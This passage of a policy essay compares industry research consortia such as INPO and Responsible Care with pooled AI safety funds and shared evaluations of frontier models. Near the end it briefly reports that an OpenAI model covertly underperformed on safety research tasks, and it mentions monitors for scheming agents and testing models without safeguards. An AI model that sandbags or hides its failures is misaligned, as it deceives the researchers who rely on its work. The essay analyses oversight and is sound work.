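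A carmaker that pays for health research has a financial reason to prefer a reassuring answer, and it knows its engines well enough to tell which pollutants would be awkward to study. If the answer is wrong, the people who breathe the exhaust bear most of the harm, and the company may not suffer unless someone else discovers the mistake.

HEI keeps the useful parts of GAO's advice without letting industry lead. Manufacturers pay a large share of the costs and say which technologies are coming, but independent scientists choose the studies. EPA doesn't lead either, which is just as important, because the research may show that one of its rules was a mistake.

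Companies can still have a good reason to pay on these terms. Without HEI, EPA could base its limits on research the carmakers had no part in planning, and judges and the public would probably dismiss any study the carmakers ran themselves. A result from HEI is harder for either side to dismiss. The carmakers have supported HEI for more than 45 years, so they presumably think that credibility is worth the risk of an unwelcome finding.

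Who should lead an AI research project depends on who suffers if it gets the wrong answer. Developers can reasonably lead a project to make training runs crash less often, since they pay for the crashes. They should not lead tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, because a mistake would mostly harm outsiders. Research on models that ignore instructions is a mixed case, so developers could lead the work on everyday failures, such as a model deleting the wrong files, and advise an independent board that leads the rest.

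## Whether consortia changed how industries behave

Research improves safety only if companies act on it. A consortium can get companies to adopt a shared technical standard, such as a common way to test a valve. It can change their practice, so that they test every valve before installing it. It can also reduce harm, so that fewer valves leak and fewer workers get hurt. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next, and a reduction in harm is the hardest to prove.

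### SEMATECH's standards and the chip roadmap

SEMATECH developed common methods for qualifying equipment, or showing that a machine works well enough to use in production. It also began work on standards for the software that connects machines in a factory. GAO found that such standards save money for both chip makers and their suppliers. If ten chip makers want ten different versions of a machine, the supplier has to design them all and charge for the extra work. One member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted common standards if companies had continued to act alone.

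In June 1990 SEMATECH's members also approved guidelines for working with their main American suppliers. Chip makers had traditionally kept suppliers at a distance. Under the guidelines, members were to share their long-term plans, support suppliers' product development, and report how machines performed in their factories, including any recurring faults. GAO later interviewed executives at 26 suppliers. Of these, 23 said that relations with members had improved, and 20 expected further improvement.

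The interviews are decent evidence that practice changed, but they recorded opinions rather than how often machines broke down. Members had an obvious reason to follow the guidelines voluntarily, since a chip maker that tells its supplier about a recurring fault is likely to get a better machine.

The industry's technology roadmap worked similarly. The Semiconductor Industry Association launched it in 1992, and SEMATECH helped coordinate the work. Engineers from across the industry set out what chip factories would need over the next 15 years and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. A new generation of chips requires many new machines and materials at about the same time, so a supplier that finishes its part too early has no customers. The roadmap gave suppliers shared dates, and they followed it because they could lose sales if they missed them.

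Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH's 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between chip generations. By the late 1990s, chip makers were introducing a new generation about every two years instead of every three. The roadmap probably helped, but companies also treated its dates as targets to beat, so competition may explain much of the speedup.

None of these standards required a company to give up sales or spend money mainly for other people's benefit. Safety rules often do.

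### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that every US nuclear utility belongs to.

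The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.

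The INPO team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators respond to events in a simulator and looked at maintenance, training and whether managers fixed known problems. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only for formal compliance. It shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

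INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Roughly 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer." The executives could also lend a struggling plant some of their own experts. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

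The grades affected insurance too. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it charged less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had tried.

A nuclear accident could also cost every reactor owner money, because the Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's own liability insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another.

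Even so, INPO had little authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of pressure from other companies. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. The problems continued for more than two years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. INPO helped bring about the removal of the utility's leaders, but only in 1988, after the shutdown.

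INPO and the NRC meet four times a year, and INPO tells the regulator when it finds a serious problem at a particular plant. Utilities therefore know that ignoring a private warning may lead to a public order.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

US reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91 percent in 2010. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), written by a former head of INPO, shows that the typical reactor was available to run about 91 percent of the time in 2014. High output suggests that fewer faults are forcing plants to shut down, but it is an indirect measure of safety. A company can also increase output for a while by postponing maintenance.

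Injuries are no better a measure. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from a US commercial nuclear plant had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. That period includes more than 20 years before INPO existed, so the record cannot show what INPO added.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and electricity deregulation in the 1990s gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. All the utilities belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The same problem makes it hard to measure how much pooled flight data improved aviation safety.

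INPO's system also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the official investigation, calls this a preventable near miss. The investigators blamed the NRC, the plant's owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. They did not name INPO, but part of its job was to spread such lessons between plants.

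INPO clearly changed how utilities run their plants. It probably made accidents less likely as well, but nobody can say by how much.

### The chemical industry's code without inspectors

The chemical industry also began to regulate itself after a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

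The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing cuts in waste but didn't specify their size. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

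One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the reports. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes but had never done so.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two ways a self-regulation programme can fail. Heavy polluters may join to improve their image, and members may stop making an effort after joining. But members might also learn from one another, or feel embarrassed in front of other executives if they fall behind.

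To find out which happened, King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that US law requires from factories. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

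Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and from 1990 they improved more slowly. King and Lenox also found that the annual rate of improvement in emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the whole period, so members were not necessarily polluting more than before.

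The result is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. But no test showed that the programme sped up members' progress.

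### Later studies of pollution and accidents

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure at a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing else had changed there. If the programme works, pollution should then fall in Louisiana.

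A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and usually found no difference in pollution per employee. It found an increase, of 7 to 9 percent, only in some tests of air pollution. Neither version found that members had cut pollution more than other companies on average.

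The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

This estimate depends heavily on the economists' statistical model. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. According to the model, members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-members' rate. That is a very large gap to infer, even if members' plants were more dangerous to begin with. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme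 probably prevented some accidents, but 69 percent may be much too high.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies reduced accidents but not pollution, despite promising both, because preventing accidents saved them money. An explosion destroys equipment and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the study.

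### Why outside certification made little difference

Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the trade association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor.

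Two studies compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

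Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a small improvement. But the type of inspection probably matters too. Responsible Care's auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting pollution targets while choosing very easy ones. INPO's inspectors spend two weeks watching people run a plant, and INPO's grades affect what the owner pays for insurance.

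### Four conditions that helped norms spread

King, one of the economists who first tested Responsible Care, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. The differences between SEMATECH, INPO and Responsible Care suggest a slightly different list.

| Condition | SEMATECH's standards | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
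|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the norm saves members money | Yes | Often, through higher output and cheaper insurance | For accidents more than for pollution | For shared methods, but rarely for costly safeguards |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Not relevant | Strongly | Partly, through reputation | Partly, through reputation |
| Someone inspects compliance | Members test the machines themselves | Yes, in depth | Self-assessment at first, then certification | Patchily, and often on the developer's terms |
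| A regulator can step in | Not needed | Yes | For some pollutants and hazards | In the EU, but much less in the United States |

Developers have good reasons to adopt shared technical methods. If they all describe jailbreaks on the same scale, as the Frontier Model Forum has proposed, each can use the others' warnings without translating them. Customers reward developers for preventing everyday errors, but not for safeguards against biological weapons, which may slow a model down or block legitimate scientists. A voluntary norm to adopt such safeguards is more like Responsible Care's promise to cut pollution than like an agreement to share technical methods.

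A serious AI accident would probably hurt the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island hurt nuclear power's. But a developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, because many chatbot users can switch providers in minutes, whereas households in 1979 could not switch electricity companies. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to help pay for one another's disasters.

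A shared reputation can also encourage companies to work on the wrong problem. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by changing public perception instead of the behaviour that caused the damage. The danger is greater when the body that sets safety standards also lobbies. The oil spill commission concluded that lobbying had compromised the American Petroleum Institute's safety work. According to one industry representative, its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. INPO does not lobby, and the Frontier Model Forum says it doesn't either.

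AI is furthest behind on inspection. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spends five or six weeks on each inspection, whereas outside evaluators of AI models often get only days. Developers can also decline an evaluation, as Anthropic did with a British institute in September 2026, and no evaluator has routine access to every AI developer, as INPO does to every company in its industry.

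Voluntary supervision can fail badly when no regulator can enforce it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess many of their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers, works under much closer government control.

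From 2004 to 2009, the offshore oil industry's fatality rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission took this as evidence that safety depends on the culture and regulation around a company, as well as on the work itself. The figures do not isolate the effect of regulation, but drilling alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

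The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. If an American inspection body found a dangerous model, it could warn the public or the government, but it could not count on a regulator to stop the developer from using the model.

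### What AI could not copy from INPO

Ellis doubts that other industries can reproduce INPO. Nuclear utilities served different regions, so they competed little. They used almost the same technology and had few trade secrets to protect. A single crisis had also threatened them all, and W. S. Lee of Duke Power led their response.

Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they could hardly let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside their offices, as nuclear utilities do. An AI inspection body would instead need permanent staff who work for none of the developers, and it would have to pay enough to attract people the developers also want to hire. INPO managed to recruit such people in the nuclear industry by matching industry salaries, and its whole 2010 budget was $99 million for about 400 employees. Leading AI researchers are paid far more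 than nuclear engineers, so an AI inspection body that matched their pay might have to be much smaller.

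## Pooled grants for alignment research

Grants are easier to organise than inspections, because a fund doesn't have to send anyone into a developer's offices. Frontier developers already pay into two pooled funds for outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, runs the AI Safety Fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have supported both funds.

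### An industry fund that lost its outside administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Packard and McGovern foundations, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed, bringing the total to more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money would mainly support new ways to evaluate models and to red-team them, which means trying to make them misbehave.

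At first, the developers had the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administer the fund. The fund's advisory committee included independent experts, people with grant-making experience and experts from AI companies, so companies could advise on the grants without administering them.

In its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers instead of holding an open competition. It limited their work to models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Research on a deployed model can lead its developer to fix a fault, but it comes too late to delay the release.

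Open competitions followed in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting a year or less. The fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised not to reject applicants for criticising them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund's notice about the change presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may help the Forum find useful problems to study, but it also weakens the firewall. Representatives of the developers make up the Forum's board, so the largest companies in the field now oversee the body that distributes their money, as if a carmakers' association had taken over the Health Effects Institute.

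Biosecurity proposals were due by 20 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum named the winners on 11 December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven organisations, chosen from more than 100 applicants across several calls, received over $5 million. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. It is not public whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices.

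### What the AI Safety Fund has produced

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the fund's best-known product, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions test whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research, and come with original photographs and microscope images. A model that can explain why an experiment failed could help a legitimate scientist, but also someone trying to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says the questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

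A second project, by Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding them while reviewers checked whether publishing them would help an attacker.

The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were also funding a large laboratory study in which novices attempted a multi-step biological procedure. One group could use a leading AI model, and the other could use only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results.

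All three projects could produce findings that reflect badly on the companies that paid for them, so the fund has not avoided awkward subjects. Its approach to sensitive results is also reasonable, although the announcement sets no deadline for the laboratory study's reviewers. One weakness is that developers' safety teams can get the virology questions, so a reassuring score may only mean that a developer trained its model on them.

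The researchers behind these projects applied or started work before the Forum took over, so their record is weak evidence about its management. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and it will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project and who chooses

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and new donors had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

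The British, Canadian and Australian governments support the Alignment Project, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities and investors. Google has given to the AI Safety Fund but is not on the Alignment Project's list of donors, and Meta is on neither list. Both companies belong to the Forum and can use whatever the grantees publish. This is mild free-riding, since each developer also pays for its own safety research.

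Applicants began with a short outline, which researchers at the AI Security Institute judged on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Each shortlisted team then spent about a month improving its proposal with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) explains that this was to avoid "advocacy bias", since sponsors might favour proposals they had helped to write. The Health Effects Institute separates its two committees for much the same reason.

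However, the donors had another way to influence which projects were funded. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria." A developer could favor theoretical work over a study of its own models. Whether any company scored applications is not public.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published by OpenAI, says that the money does not influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. The timing supports this for the first round, because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February, so the grant could hardly have influenced the criteria or the proposals. But a donor that joins late may be able to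 see which projects its money will support before it commits. In a second round, applicants would also know that OpenAI was a funder.

OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This fairly describes who has the equipment, but funders have reason to be cautious about adopting it as a plan, because developers would then be the only ones examining their own most capable models.

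Many of the first grants fit OpenAI's description. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that might make it easier to predict how a model will turn out. As the institute describes them, neither project requires inside access to a developer's model. The Stanford team will also check whether one of its changes makes training faster and improves performance, so a safety grant may also make models more capable.

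A panel of seven outside experts guides the project's direction and research focus, according to the AI Security Institute. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Alignment is a small field, so a panel with no such ties might also have little expertise. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, but its guidance to applicants doesn't explain how.

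### What grantees own, publish and get paid

Grantees own what they invent. The Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. This could let the institute give a useful safety method to every developer, including those that paid nothing.

Grantees have less assurance that they can publish, because the published terms include no general right to do so. Any restrictions depend on the funder and the type of project, and the institute tells researchers to check the requirements before they release results. Investors who buy a stake in a for-profit applicant may want to keep its methods confidential. A university researcher with a government grant will probably have few problems publishing.

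The coalition also pays through several channels, so terms may vary. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) reports that four Canadian researchers in the project received funding through Canada's own AI safety programme.

The institute normally pays each month in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A team that spends £50,000 a month therefore has to cover the first £50,000 itself and wait for the institute to approve its report. A large university can manage this easily, but a small non-profit may not have the savings. The institute will consider a single advance payment in exceptional cases.

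Short grants are another problem. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the rest. A university can spend most of six months recruiting a researcher, although the institute let applicants allow time for this. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the grant ends.

A research team has little assurance that a pooled fund will open another round. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to run other academic grants but gives no reason for the change. A team that hired a researcher in the hope of renewing its first-round grant now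 has to look for other funding.

### What donated computing power is worth

Both funds are small beside the computing power that technology companies have promised to researchers. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain. That averages $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire first round of about $36 million. Participants include University College London, Imperial College and an Oxford-led group. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* notes that the researchers will get computing capacity rather than grant payments. British cloud companies are to supply it, but which companies, and on what terms, had not been settled.

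The US government has attracted far more support for science in general. Its Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to create a national AI platform for research. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The total is more than 60 times the Alignment Project's first round. Companies have a much stronger interest in getting scientists used to their products, which benefits them commercially, than in having outsiders look for dangerous behaviour.

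The list price of donated computing can also exaggerate what a company has given up. Suppose a cloud provider donates credits with a list price of $1 million. Running the chips might cost the provider $400,000, or less if they would otherwise have sat idle. The researchers could perhaps have bought the same computing elsewhere for $600,000. A government that matched the list price would then pay $1 million to match a gift that cost the donor $400,000 and saved the researchers $600,000.

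Credits also tie researchers to the donor's products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company suggests topics but welcomes others. The credits may be ideal for a team that already planned to use Tinker, but they will not pay salaries or buy access to a rival's model.

Model access is the most valuable gift, because researchers often cannot buy a substitute, but it is also easy to withdraw. A developer can retire the model a team is studying or stop offering a feature the experiment needs. Even a willing developer may have to cut researchers off. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two cases in which the US government intervened because of what new models could do. It asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it had OpenAI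 limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, but a restriction of even a few weeks could ruin a six-month project.

Researchers who use AI models in their work also face the risk that a model will underperform without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research.

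### How the two funds compare with the firewall rules

The table applies the six rules drawn from the Health Effects Institute and the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. "Not public" means the funds' announcements and guidance do not answer the question.

| Rule | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed in advance | Partly. Donors committed over $10 million at the start, and the Forum is now spending what remains. | Partly. The first round has its money, but the institute normally pays in arrears and has not held the promised second round. |
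| Appointments outside sponsors' control | Weak since 2025, because the Forum answers to its members. Who now chooses the grants is not public. | Stronger, because a government body leads. Funders may score applications, but whether companies did so is not public. |
| Separate review of results | Partly. Applicants must plan for peer review, and outside experts check some dangerous findings. | Partly. A separate panel judges proposals, but the project's own team reviews final reports. |
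| A right to publish | Mostly. The 2024 call favoured open release, with exceptions for safety and privacy. | Uncertain. Restrictions vary by funder and project. |
| Guaranteed data access | No guarantee announced. First-round grantees could study only deployed models. | Cloud and model credits, but no published guarantee of deeper access. |
| Balanced payers | Four developers and four philanthropic donors. How much each gave is not public. | Governments, companies and charities. OpenAI gave about a fifth, but most other shares are not public. |

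The Alignment Project is better structured than the AI Safety Fund, mainly because no association of developers controls it, but the Fund has a clearer publication policy. Neither gives researchers a firm right to access the models and records that only developers hold.

Neither fund's published terms require developers to report their own safety spending, so outsiders cannot apply the additionality test to the developers' gifts. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that proposals to its Challenge Fund, a related programme, should offer research that would not happen without the money. That rule can stop a university from charging the fund for work it was going to do anyway, but the institute cannot use it to find out whether a developer paid for its donation by cutting its own safety team.

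### The proposal for a "SEMATECH for AI"

In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposes a larger project. His "SEMATECH for AI" would have companies and the government jointly fund basic research that the market neglects. He would keep the consortium narrow, require substantial private funding, share the results widely and close it once it had done its job. Its research would include alternatives to large language models and new ways to evaluate what models can do.

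Frazier is right that developers, universities and non-profits duplicate some work. SEMATECH's record also supports his case for a time limit, because its members kept paying for it after the federal money ended. His evidence of SEMATECH's benefits is a weaker guide to funding safety work. He cites Intel's savings and an estimated return of $1.40 to $2.80 for each dollar invested, but neither shows that SEMATECH increased total research.

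The larger problem is that Frazier gives the same body both research that helps American companies stay ahead of foreign rivals and evaluations that may count against those companies' products. Industry can reasonably lead the research, and Frazier's warning to the government not to "micromanage innovation" is reasonable advice there. But industry should not lead the evaluations, and somebody independent has to decide what to test.

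A SEMATECH for AI could still help developers jointly build tools, such as software for inspecting a model's internal workings or making training runs more reliable. The developers might then take over the funding after a few years. Alignment research that offers them no commercial return needs a different kind of fund, and a fixed closing date might end the work.

### A fund built on the evidence

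A better grant fund would keep the Alignment Project's public leadership but require developers and governments to deposit at least three years' funding before the first competition opened. Donors could not then wait to see the list of projects before contributing, or withdraw their money after an embarrassing result.

Grants would normally last three years, and the fund would pay at the start of each six-month period. It could hold back a small final payment until the team reported its results, including failures. It could also stop paying a team that was not doing the work, but an unwelcome finding would never be a reason to stop.

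A large private grant shows one way to attach conditions to funding without judging research results. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding for the alignment research group and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution can spend the money on whichever chips and models it needs, and the grant was confirmed within six weeks of the first conversation. The arrangement's weakness is that it begins with a single funder. Resolution also expects the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing to bring far more philanthropic money into the field. Donors whose wealth depends on a developer's share price may be almost as reluctant as the developer to see bad news about its models.

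An independent scientific body, such as a national academy, could appoint the selection committee for fixed terms. Developers would suggest problems and explain what was technically possible, but they would not score or vote on proposals. The fund could keep the Alignment Project's practice of helping applicants improve their proposals, as long as the people who helped still took no part in the final decision.

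Each developer that joined would sign a contract setting out which models researchers could use, how deeply they could examine them and for how long. A developer that retired a model during a study would have to keep a working copy available to the research team until the study ended. If a government restricted access, the fund would extend the grant or pay for the team to move to an open model. The fund should ask for cash wherever researchers can buy what they need. When it accepts credits towards a developer's share of the costs, it should value them at the developer's cost or the cheapest market price, whichever is lower.

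Researchers would publish freely, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm. The Forum's laboratory study is a useful precedent, because independent experts were to decide on its release. A fund should add a deadline, perhaps 60 days, for publishing either the paper or a summary with a reason for withholding the rest. A developer could ask the reviewers to remove a dangerous procedure, but not a finding that made its product look bad.

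Every developer in the fund would also report its own safety spending so the fund could apply the additionality test. An auditor could check the figures in confidence and publish totals that did not reveal a company's plans.

### What it would cost and why it might fail

If the fund supported 60 teams at £450,000 a year each, three years of grants would cost £81 million. These grants would be more generous than the Alignment Project's, which averaged £450,000 in total and could cover up to two years. If administration took 10 percent of the budget, as it did in the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, the total would be £90 million, or £30 million a year. Governments could pay half, and the Forum's six members could each pay £2.5 million a year. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project would cover its share for more than two years. Computing power for large experiments would be extra.

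Developers might refuse the terms. OpenAI's gift suggests that a company will give a few million pounds without choosing the grants, but there is no comparable evidence that any developer will guarantee deep access to its models. A fund that insisted on access from every donor could get neither access nor money. It would be safer to accept money without access, give those donors no special privileges, and publish which companies had granted access and which had declined. The fund could then start with research on theory and open models, though this would leave many of the most important questions about closed models unanswered.

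Three years is also a long time in AI, and a project that looks promising in its first year may be pointless by its second because models have changed or an AI system can do the work in a week. Grantees would therefore need freedom to change their methods and even their questions, with the committee's agreement. The fund could keep perhaps a tenth of its money for small, fast grants. It would still waste some money on mistakes that a funder paying month by month could avoid, but researchers need the longer commitment to hire people and follow up awkward results.

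Governments would also find the advance payment difficult. Many set their budgets annually, and the Environmental Protection Agency's reduced support for the Health Effects Institute shows that a public sponsor can be less dependable than private ones. A legislature could put several years' money in an endowment, but a later government might object to losing control of the spending.

Another objection is that the fund would give developers good publicity for very little money, as the tobacco industry's research council did for cigarette makers. Having an independent committee choose the grants reduces this risk only if the committee funds some research whose findings could hurt the donors. The fund could publish how many of its grants examined donors' own products, which would make it easy to see if it was funding only harmless theory.

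A voluntary fund lets companies like Meta use the results without contributing. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would spread the cost more fairly and would be harder to cancel after a bad result. But it would need legislation, and developers could lobby for influence over the research in exchange for accepting it. A voluntary fund could start sooner, and legislators could use a few years of its accounts to better judge how large a levy to set.

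## Shared safety evaluations of frontier models

In a shared safety evaluation, one outside body runs the same tests on several developers' models. The developers avoid paying for the same test several times, and governments can compare the results. The evaluation can't proceed without the developers' cooperation, because its purpose is to examine closed models that companies are about to release. If developers refuse to open their models to a grant fund, the fund can still pay for theory and for work on open models.

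### What a shared evaluation needs

A tester needs the model before its release, ideally both with and without safeguards. Testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could do, while testing it without them shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

The developer can run the model on its own servers and give the tester remote access, or it can hand over a copy. If it uses its own servers, it may be able to record the test questions and train later models on them. Handing over a copy creates a risk of espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

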